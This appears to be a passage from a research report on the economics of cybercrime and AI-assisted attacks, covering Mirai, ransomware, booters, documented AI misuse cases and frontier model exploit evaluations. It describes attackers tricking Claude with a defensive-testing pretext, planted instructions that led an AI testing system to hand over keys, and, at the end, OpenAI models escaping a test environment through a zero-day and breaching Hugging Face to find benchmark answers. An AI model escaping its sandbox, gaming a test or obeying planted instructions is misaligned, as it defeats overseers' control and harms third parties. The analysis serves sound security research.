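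Mirai's operators used the infected devices for denial-of-service attacks. In September 2016 they hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average of the 269 attacks the site had suffered since 2012. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that novice techniques could now threaten some of the best-defended targets on the internet. Guessing factory passwords was not new, so this is a clear case of scale alone putting a well-defended target within reach.

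On 30 September Mirai's author published the source code, apparently because he feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy. Other people quickly set up their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate groups of control servers, though they could not prove that each had a different owner. Three weeks after the release, one of these groups, distinct from the original, was used to attack Dyn, which ran part of the internet's address system. The attack disrupted Amazon, Netflix and PayPal, among others, though the attacker was probably aiming at PlayStation's servers.

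Publication did not lead to lasting growth in the number of infected devices. Between 200,000 and 300,000 devices were infected in September. The number reached 600,000 at the end of November, after someone added an exploit for a flaw in home routers, then fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. Part of that fall came after the telephone company Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers.

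The new operators largely competed for the same devices. Mirai removed rival programs from every device it infected, and some operators attacked each other's control servers. When the supply of vulnerable devices is the main constraint, attackers get smaller shares as their number grows.

It is harder to say whether publication increased the number of attacks. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims over five months, but their monitoring began only three days before the release, so there is almost no earlier data for comparison. Longer-term data suggest that the code remained useful. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) reports that counts of malware for connected devices rose from 13,281 in 2016 to 80,853 in 2018, and that Mirai accounted for about half in one of those years. Those figures don't show how many devices were infected or what the damage cost.

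### Ransomware on commission

Ransomware as a service divides the work between developers and affiliates. The developers write the program that scrambles the files and run the website where victims pay. The affiliates, who don't need to know how to code, break into victims' networks, install the program and keep most of the ransom.

Of these cases, ransomware involved the largest payments. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that victims paid about $220 million in 2019 and a record $1.25 billion in 2023. Payments then fell to about $890 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. These estimates tend to rise as the company identifies more of the gangs' accounts, so the 2025 drop may turn out to be smaller.

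The rise had causes besides the affiliate system. Over the same years, gangs turned to larger companies, began stealing files as well as scrambling them, and found it easier to turn cryptocurrency into cash. The fall also has several plausible causes. Police took over the servers of LockBit, then the most active group, in February 2024. A rival called ALPHV closed within weeks, after keeping a ransom it owed to an affiliate. Victims had also become less willing to pay. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with gangs, reported that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and 25% in late 2024.

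Attacks did not fall along with the payments. Gangs claimed to have hit about 50% more victims in 2025, although they have reason to exaggerate. Lower payments also don't necessarily mean lower losses, because a company that refuses to pay must still rebuild its systems.

### How much of cybercrime was for sale

These cases are famous, so they are a biased sample. *Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) looked for the wider pattern by listing the components that common criminal schemes need, such as malware, hosting and ways to cash out, and checking which were on sale in eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017. Sellers offered most of the components, but choice was often limited and sales were often modest. Total revenue over the whole period was at least $15 million, which is small for an industry that supposedly sold ready-made tools and services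 for crime.

Services for cashing out had the most listings and earned the most, which fits the evidence that getting paid is a bottleneck. The study did not cover private deals or closed forums, where experienced criminals may prefer to trade, so it probably understates the market. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a beginner in those years could buy all the parts of a profitable crime and put them together.

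Total losses did not explode either, at least up to 2019. In *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019) repeated their 2012 survey of costs and found much the same overall picture, even though booters, exploit kits and Mirai had all spread in between. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. Crimes that exist only because of computers cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, compared with tens of dollars for defences.

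Anderson and colleagues did not try to isolate the effect of cheap tools, and better defences could have offset a rise in attacks and kept the totals stable. Their survey also came out before ransomware payments grew more than fivefold, so a 2019 conclusion that cheap, widely available tools were mostly harmless would have been wrong within about a year.

### Money, choke points and patches

The cases differ most in how easily users could make money with the cheap tool, whether anyone could shut down its supply, and how quickly the weakness it exploited went away.

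| Tool | What users gained | What police or companies could close | How quickly the weakness went away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public exploit code | Access only | Very little, since anyone can keep a copy | At the speed of each owner's patching |
| Exploit kits | Infected computers to rob or resell | A few authors and their servers | Quickly, by 2016 |
| Booters | Disruption, seldom money | Websites, payment accounts, adverts | No patch exists, but victims can buy protection |
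| Mirai | Disruption, some of it possibly for hire | Control servers, but not the code | Slowly, except where a telephone company could update devices |
| Ransomware as a service | Ransoms, often very large | Operators' servers and some payment routes | Slowly, in firms that patch late |

Losses depended more on how much money attackers could collect than on how many attacks they carried out. Booters carried out hundreds of thousands of attacks a year, but these mostly annoyed people playing games. Ransomware gangs attacked far fewer victims and collected as much as $1.25 billion in a year, because cryptocurrency let affiliates collect payment from almost any organisation that needed its files. A forecast based only on the price of an attack would have wrongly predicted larger losses from booters than from ransomware.

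Closing a central point that many attackers depended on usually helped for weeks rather than years. Cutting off payments may be a partial exception. When PayPal shut the accounts of vDOS, a large booter, only 11% of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. The most lasting decline was in exploit kits, where arrests coincided with faster patching.

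### From fixed tools to AI models

An exploit kit loses value as owners patch the flaws it uses. An AI model can analyze the patched version and look for another way in. This is probably the most important difference between AI and the earlier tools, though it is one of degree. Blackhole's rent included new exploits, and Mirai's operators tried 48 new sets of passwords in under four months. Those tools stayed effective for as long as skilled people were willing to update them. A model makes that work cheaper, and one that can find zero-days, as Astra could by September 2026, eases the shortage that helped cause the kits' decline. That decline is therefore a weak reason to expect AI-assisted attacks to fade in the same way.

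However, adapting faster does not guarantee more victims, and even an attacker with a capable AI model still needs vulnerable systems to attack. One of the Mirai groups that changed their password lists fastest ranked only 19th of 33 by the traffic its devices generated. The group that attacked Dyn ranked first, though its program showed no sign of development.

How easily anyone can cut off the supply depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can watch how customers use it, refuse requests and close accounts. Nobody had that kind of control over earlier tools, so defenders had to hunt for the services that supplied them. Grier and colleagues found that the web addresses hosting exploit kits lasted a median of 2.5 hours, while Google typically took 17 hours to flag the ones it caught.

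But attackers can change suppliers. In 2022 the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived the seizures, and new booters replaced those that had closed. If several companies host models of similar ability, an attacker refused by one may simply switch to another.

A model whose weights anyone can download is more like Mirai's source code, because its developer can't monitor how people use it or take it back. In 2018, courts sentenced three men for creating and using Mirai, but by then other people had been running their own copies for two years. The only defence that clearly reduced infections was fixing the devices, which in the surveyors' case would mean patching the gateway.

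Monitoring will probably stop beginners more often than experienced gangs. The British adverts worked on people who were still searching for a booter, and Vu and colleagues suspect that seizures mainly drove out uncommitted operators. A teenager who gets a warning from a model's developer may well give up, but a ransomware affiliate who expects £40,000 from attacking another office has more reason to open a new account or download an unmonitored model.

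## Have recorded attacks with AI been cheaper or new?

Most AI-assisted attacks that companies and governments have described since 2025 used familiar techniques. AI cut the labour they needed, sped them up and let one person handle more victims. The main exceptions are zero-days that attackers found with a model's help. The record also has gaps, including in areas where new kinds of attack would appear.

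### One hacker and 17 victims

In the summer of 2025 a hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, according to The Japan Times (2025), and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

The scheme was old, since ransomware gangs had been stealing files for years, but it now took fewer people. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that one person could now do what might have needed a team. He was comparing one sophisticated attacker with several, so in Rodriguez and colleagues' terms this is throughput uplift (more attacks per expert), not capability uplift (beginners doing expert work).

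Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers the case and another that looks more like capability uplift. Under the heading "no-code malware", it describes AI-generated ransomware offered for sale as a service.

### Spies who delegated most of the work

Three months later Anthropic reported a more automated case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that the company identified as Chinese and state-sponsored tricked Claude into treating the operation as a security firm's defensive testing. The group then used Claude against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

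If people did only the remaining 10% to 20%, the same staff could run five to ten such campaigns in the time one used to take. The top of that range would match the tenfold saving that Google DeepMind once used as a threshold. But the actual saving may be smaller, because the work left to people may require the most skill and the highest pay, and an agent may take many steps that a person would have skipped. The estimate of how the work was split also comes from the company whose model was used.

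A government with enough specialists could have attacked the same 30 organisations without AI. So on a strict reading of the novelty criterion, this was an old kind of operation carried out by far fewer people.

### Familiar attacks, different economics

The fullest public record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases give mixed evidence on whether attacks with AI have been cheaper or new.

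| Attackers | Targets | What AI made cheaper, faster or larger | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian spies, whom Anthropic links to the group known as Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Most stages, from phishing to sorting stolen data | No new technique |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | Software suppliers and their customers, an airline, an energy company | Bulk theft within hours of getting in | No new technique |
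| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | A search for flaws that ran while its owners were away | Previously unknown flaws in security products |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | One method, repeated with small changes | Planted instructions that fooled an AI system |
| A French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations, with access to at least 14 | One person did the work of a team | A previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software |

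Anthropic concluded that the attacks were familiar but their economics had changed. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing, and none of the operations depended on a technique new to defenders. This is fairly strong evidence against a wave of new techniques, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had, which should exaggerate novelty.

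In one ShinyHunters case, an operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access codes that programmers had left inside by mistake. Florêncio and Herley argued in 2011 that careless people were safe because finding them cost more than their accounts were worth. That argument starts to fail at this scale, but the operator searched with an existing scanning program, so it isn't clear how much of the saving came from AI. In another case, an affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

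Some of the attackers avoided paying for AI by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and let the developer bill that customer. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks, and the French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month. An estimate like $50 of computing per attack is therefore too high for a thief, who only has to find a key. The theft also hides the attacker, since the activity appears under the customer's name.

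The Russian case comes closest to showing that saving attackers time can create a different kind of threat. Security products recognise malware partly by features they have seen before, so attackers used to have to spend time rewriting a program each time it was detected. This group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its tools, rebuilt any that they had, and repeated the process until the tools passed. Rewriting malware to avoid detection is an old practice, but if it takes almost no time, a defence that relied on slowing attackers down loses much of its value. Anthropic says only that capable attackers can now outpace such detection "at least in theory".

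People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to make money from it. Anthropic also found that more automation did not mean more harm, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. This reliance on people fits the earlier evidence that collecting the money remains a bottleneck.

Anthropic argues that lower costs make previously marginal targets worth attacking, as the profit condition predicts. Its cases do little to confirm this, because the victims are mostly ministries, political parties, technology suppliers and other organisations of some size, and none is like the nine surveyors. But a collection of notable cases would leave out such firms even if attackers were hitting thousands of them.

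### What most misusers do

Larger samples give a better idea of everyday misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differed from the rest in how well they organised AI agents to work together, and no longer in technical skill. Of the accounts, 67.3% had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

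Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, reports that attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. For example, they ask for organisation charts of large companies to learn whom to deceive in finance or personnel. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because Anthropic counted banned users, and a user who wrote malware once may have spent the rest of their time on research.

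Neither sample shows whether the users made more money. Collier, Hughes and Thomas found earlier that AI coding tools gave criminals little benefit. That finding may not hold for the attackers of late 2026, because agents that carry out whole intrusions save a different kind of labour.

### Zero-days in attackers' hands

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit held by an attacker that it believed AI had helped to develop. Several criminal groups were planning to use it in a mass attack. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems, and it let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the second check after a password.

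As far as anyone knows, the exploit did little or no harm. An attacker needed a valid password to use the flaw. Google told the software's maintainers and thinks it may have stopped the campaign before it began. Mistakes in the criminals' own code probably also hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

The flaw came from the programmer's mistaken assumption about whom the software could trust. Conventional search tools look for crashes and mishandled input, and this code neither crashed nor matched anything they check for. Google argues that language models are better at finding such flaws because they can compare a programmer's apparent intent with what the code does. A careful human reader could have noticed the same contradiction, so the model replaced expensive expert attention. In the terms set out earlier,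 this was a new vulnerability but not a new technique.

The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's cases routinely searched for zero-days, and one of its automated processes produced more than a dozen possible ones in network equipment in a single month. In the 2025 experiment by Carlini and colleagues, 19 of the 54 flaws a model reported were real. At that rate, about four of a dozen would be real, which is still a lot for a small group when one zero-day can take an expert months. In a separate effort, the group developed exploits for several kinds of network and security equipment and tried to break into the same kinds of equipment at government organisations.

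The French-speaking activist's campaign is the clearest case of harm. Claude helped the activist develop and debug an exploit for the WordPress flaw, and the exploit worked on at least four victims' websites. The wider campaign also stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, but through a different weakness. So by mid-2026 at least one attacker had used a model's help to break into real websites through an undocumented flaw. However, the victims were not hardened targets, and most of the activist's other methods were ordinary.

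Malware that queries an AI model while it runs is more plausibly a new technique. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November that attackers were using "novel AI-enabled malware" that changes its behaviour during an attack. A later example, PROMPTSPY, runs on Android phones and sends a description of the screen to one of Google's Gemini models, which returns instructions on where to tap. The mechanism is new, but a criminal controlling the phone by hand could tap the same buttons, so the model again saves the attacker labour. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store.

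The attack on AI companies is different, because it could not have happened before its targets used AI. The criminal planted instructions in material that one company's automated testing system would read. The system obeyed them and handed over the keys it held. Brundage and colleagues predicted threats of this sort in 2018. But the novelty comes from the victim's AI, and a developer could not remove it by restricting how well a model attacks conventional software. (The criminal was hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and failed.)

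### The autumn of 2026

Attacks with AI agents then seem to have become much more common. Much of this apparent increase involved Artex, an open-source program that connects a language model to hacking tools and lets it work through an intrusion. A Chinese security engineer released it in August 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. He denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and withdrew it after criminals began using it, but other people already had copies, as with Mirai's source code.

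Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints an alert about Artex that the FBI issued on 13 November. Criminals and others had been using Artex since at least August, in finance, government, energy, healthcare and several other sectors. Some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, and the FBI judged that people with minimal expertise could now run complex attacks on many targets at once. In South Korea, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. After a breach affecting a cloud backup service, attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations.

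Researchers also found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. That number shows how widely the program has spread, but not how many attacks or attackers there were. Some panels may belong to people who test networks with the owner's permission, the original purpose of tools like this.

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, Britain's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors. Martin reports that the agency named Artex as the tool getting the most attention, and that Artex was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. The NCSC attributed the rise to the wide availability of such tools, cheap open models, and illegally resold access to commercial models. It judged that basic good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools also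 generate a lot of conspicuous traffic, which makes them easy to detect, though future versions may be quieter.

On 5 December, the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It described campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. Despite the term "super intelligence", the behaviour in the alert is mostly familiar. The attackers look for exposed login pages, try common passwords and combine minor configuration mistakes until they control a system. The FBI stresses the speed of the attacks. It advises organisations to let their systems cancel stolen passwords and isolate infected machines automatically, and to have people review the decision afterwards. The speed of the attacks is enough to justify this change in how networks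 are defended.

These statements are slightly at odds with earlier ones. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. According to Martin, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws on 3 November, when the NCSC launched its annual review. Three weeks later, the agency said that a marked rise had begun in September.

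All three can be true. Suppose a country suffers 10,000 attacks a month, 100 of them carried out by AI agents. If agents then carry out 400 and the number of other attacks stays the same, AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled while total attacks have risen by 3%. Martin's account of the November statement gives no figure for the rise, so the quickly growing problem it describes could be small or large.

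### Attacks that nobody records

Investigators can rarely see an attacker's use of AI directly. Google inferred the use of AI in the May exploit from the code's style, which included long explanatory notes, a textbook layout and a severity score that seemed to be hallucinated. Google had high confidence in this inference, but a more careful criminal could have removed these signs in a few minutes. The noisy tools of autumn 2026 are likewise the easiest to catch. Known cases therefore over-represent careless attackers, and AI is probably involved in a larger share of attacks than is recorded.

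Developers have a clearer view, but only of their own services. Anthropic can examine what people do with Claude, but Google did not think Gemini had been used for the May exploit, so it had no conversation to read. When an attacker runs an open model on a private computer, no developer can see how it is used. A state agency with sensitive targets and its own hardware has strong reasons to work that way, and its operations are the most likely to include new techniques.

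New techniques are also harder to notice, because defenders look for what they have seen before. Suppose they detect half of all familiar attacks but only one in twenty new ones. If the record then holds 98 familiar attacks and 2 new ones, the true numbers are 196 and 40, so new attacks make up 17% of all attacks but only 2% of the record. These detection rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown, but the example shows how a record of mostly familiar attacks can understate the share of new ones.

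Other errors push the counts up. After the FBI published the signs of an Artex intrusion, victims could recognise attacks they would previously have blamed on an ordinary hacker. If investigators identify one AI-assisted attack in ten before an alert and four in ten after it, recorded attacks quadruple even if the real number stays the same. People may also blame AI for unrelated problems. The November alert coincided with failures at Microsoft 365, several American banks and the Federal Aviation Administration, which halted flights for hours. Stanton (2026) found in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of these failures to Artex.

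Commercial interests probably matter too. Anthropic and Google sell AI models, and Google also sells security services, so both gain from appearing vigilant. A first case also attracts more attention than later ones. Yet both companies sometimes made less dramatic claims. Google's next report described a criminal who used AI agents to collect thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. But Google still thought the threat was changing gradually, SecurityBrief Asia reported.

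There is better evidence that attacks have become faster than that they have become cheaper. Investigators can often time an intrusion from a victim's logs, but they seldom know what the attacker spent or how long the same job would have taken without AI. Klein's comparison with a team is an expert's judgement, as is Anthropic's statement that its 2026 cases would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Both are plausible, but neither is based on a matched comparison of attackers with and without a model.

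The record also lags behind the technology. All of Anthropic's cyber cases up to August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on the more capable Fable and Mythos, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their usefulness for attacks. The cases show attackers using familiar techniques with the models they could get, but they are poor evidence of what the same attackers would do with an unrestricted model as capable as Astra.

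## What new offensive capabilities have AI models shown?

A zero-day has no patch, and attacks that use one may go undetected because security products often look for traffic like that of earlier attacks. According to figures that Pesoli and colleagues cite, attackers had used about 29% of the 884 vulnerabilities on VulnCheck's 2025 list by the day each was published, so many victims had no chance to patch.

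Zero-days have been scarce. Google counted only 90 that attackers used in 2025. Tests of the strongest models show more clearly than recorded attacks whether AI has ended that scarcity.

### Mythos and the old bugs

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that Anthropic's new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in about a month, including zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Less than a year earlier, Carlini had led the study that judged models not yet good at finding zero-days in popular software.

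The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model ran in parallel, each focusing on a different file, and a final copy checked whether each report was real and important. Professional contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic published its results in April 2026, so outsiders could check very few of them.

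One of the fixed flaws was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine over the internet. Another went undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, even though automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In FreeBSD, a related operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit for it with no help after the first request. The exploit gave anyone who could reach an affected server complete control of it.

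These new vulnerabilities involved old techniques. The FreeBSD flaw was a buffer overflow, like the one in the surveyors' gateway. Carlini and colleagues say the model's methods were well understood, and that only the flaws and the ways it combined them were novel. They add that most human attackers don't invent techniques either. Some of the flaws may already have been known to someone. Pesoli and colleagues point out that offensive researchers have searched these programs for decades, so one of them could have found a flaw that went unpatched for 27 years and kept it secret.

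The OpenBSD search cost much less than a human team would have. Its 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833 before anyone checked it. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

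Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor at writing exploits. In the Firefox experiment where Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two crude exploits, Mythos Preview produced 181 working ones. Some of the browser's defences were absent in both cases. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. This ability was new to those engineers, though specialists already had it.

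In several thousand scans of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them. The model succeeded only in attacks that began with an ordinary user's account on the machine.

Mythos Preview's best claim to a new technique came from ExploitBench, a test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. The test uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and many other programs. A model gets each flaw and its patch and tries to build an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine on 21 of the 41. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while the model's worked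 almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, had privately discussed the plan the model used with the writer of an earlier exploit. They had dismissed it as too complex, and Lee knew of no public description of it. A model that does such work cheaply can therefore produce a new exploit from an idea that people have already had and set aside.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before similar models became common. Cheng and colleagues say a main reason for this caution was that the model could assemble complete attacks as well as find flaws. But Anthropic also argued in its announcement that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit flaws had fallen dramatically. Its decision to restrict a model known for zero-days therefore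 rested partly on attacks becoming cheaper.

### How Astra reached Critical

OpenAI's staff concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that they could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September, after more tests.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated, because the model had probably seen material about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to get in.

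OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained control of the engine much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing far less text. Although the test was meant to measure how well a model exploits known vulnerabilities, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

The strongest evidence came from long trials against a widely used browser and an operating system, neither of which OpenAI has named. OpenAI's security experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the search. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the test build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release,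 which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit ran commands on the computer itself when the browser opened a file. In the operating system trial, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control in under 12 hours.

Astra's results extend a trend, since Mythos Preview had already attacked hardened software. They are new mainly in what Astra found and how little direction it needed. OpenAI withholds the details of the exploits, so outsiders cannot rule out a new technique, but nothing in its account suggests one. OpenAI attributes the rating to Astra's ability to find and exploit zero-days, not to the "novel strategies" that would also meet the threshold.

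The threshold requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, but the supervised trials covered two. OpenAI's other tests add some breadth. Astra succeeded in 10 of 22 challenges modelled on software OpenAI uses internally, nearly all involving zero-days, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in one. These results reasonably support a precautionary rating, because waiting for proof across many more systems would mean developing the model without the safeguards. They are weaker evidence that Astra can break into any well-defended system someone chooses.

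OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger training to refuse harmful requests and monitoring that can stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Most users cannot use the abilities the tests measured. In its default form, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% for approved defenders.

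### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished in six of ten attempts and was also the first to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower.

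Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The tests show that a model can complete a long attack once it is inside a weak network. This kind of attack is familiar, so most of what is new is the lower cost of doing it without 20 hours of skilled labour.

Irregular tested Astra on real, current software and devices in which nobody had planted a flaw. Astra met the objective in 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates by difficulty:

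| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one that let an attacker run commands on a widely used database server. Each of Astra's successes also cost about a third as much as Sol's, assuming the same price per token. But the two models scored almost the same on separate tests of evading detection, at 52% and 51%.

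Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI reported success against a hardened browser and operating system. Part of the difference may be effort, since OpenAI let Astra run for days with dozens of assistants. The two may also define "hardened" differently. In Irregular's browser challenge, for example, Astra took over the engine, but the testers had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that confines a web page's code. Irregular notes that a real attack would need a second exploit to get past it. OpenAI reports that Astra did get past the sandbox in its own trial. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that strong defences still make attacks harder but no longer reliably prevent them.

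### Flaws in cryptography software

Mythos Preview also found flaws in popular cryptography libraries, the software that encrypts messages and proves that a website is genuine. Carlini and colleagues attribute these flaws to mistakes in how programmers implemented the algorithms. The algorithms themselves were sound, so a software update can fix the flaws.

An attack that exploits a weakness in the design of a cryptographic algorithm is a better candidate for a new technique. The weakness affects every correct implementation, so no single patch removes it, and everyone who uses the algorithm has to switch to a different one.

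Cryptographers measure attacks by the computation they require, so even a weakness of that kind may pose no immediate threat. Suppose the best known attack on a cipher takes 2^128 steps and a new one takes 2^100. The new attack takes about 270 million times fewer steps, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. Such an attack would become dangerous only if running it became much cheaper. System owners may need to act before then, because replacing an algorithm across many systems takes years.

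### When zero-days become cheap

When a zero-day took months of work, an attacker would save it for a target such as a ministry or a bank. It therefore made sense to treat new flaws as a danger to hardened targets and old flaws as a danger to everyone else. That is why people have usually thought of zero-days as the clearest case for the novelty criterion and mass attacks as the clearest case for the cost criterion.

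In the earlier example, an exploit that cost £100,000 to develop was not worth using against a make of gateway with only 30 owners. If a model cuts that cost to £1,500, the average profit of £1,950 from the first office covers it, and attacking all 30 leaves the gang £57,000 ahead. Zero-days then become profitable to use against the surveyors, just as other cheap attacks are, and patching promptly no longer protects them.

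Models are also getting quicker at turning known flaws into exploits, which shrinks the difference between known flaws and zero-days. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those it tried. One of the harder exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000. If an exploit arrives the day after a patch, an owner who installs updates within a week is exposed for up to six days to what is effectively a zero-day attack.

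Cheaper labour can also defeat defences that only make an attack tedious, which Carlini and colleagues distinguish from those that make it impossible. A barrier that takes an expert three weeks of dull work to get past will turn away most attackers, but not one who can leave a model running overnight. For the system's owner, an attack that used to be impractical has become possible only because it is cheaper.

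The novelty and cost criteria overlap for zero-days. A model that finds them in well-defended software meets the novelty criterion, but it usually does so by making expert work cheap, which also meets the cost criterion. Even in its threat assessment for Astra, OpenAI considers whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that severe attacks require.

Pesoli and colleagues expect cheap bug reports to become common while complete, dependable attacks stay expensive, because buyers pay for secrecy and reliability as well as access. In 2024 one buyer reportedly offered up to $3 million for working access through Chrome. Astra's 41 hours of work on a browser weaken the prediction, although OpenAI has not published what the computing cost. The flat scores on evading detection support it, since an intruder who sets off alarms has less to sell. The two results are compatible if the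 price of attacks falls first for attackers who don't mind being noticed, such as ransomware gangs, and later for spies.

Cheaper attacks and new kinds of attack overlap only partly. An attack through a flaw that became public a year ago counts only as a cheaper attack, however many firms it reaches. A new mathematical method can matter before anyone can afford to use it.

### An intrusion with no attacker

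In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test that required them to write exploits for hundreds of known flaws. OpenAI said they became "hyperfocused" on finding the solutions (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). They used a lot of computing power and found a zero-day in third-party software on OpenAI's internal systems, which let them escape the test environment and reach the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that they then targeted Hugging Face as a likely source of the answers.

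OpenAI found no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, similarly said in a Fortune report (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do.

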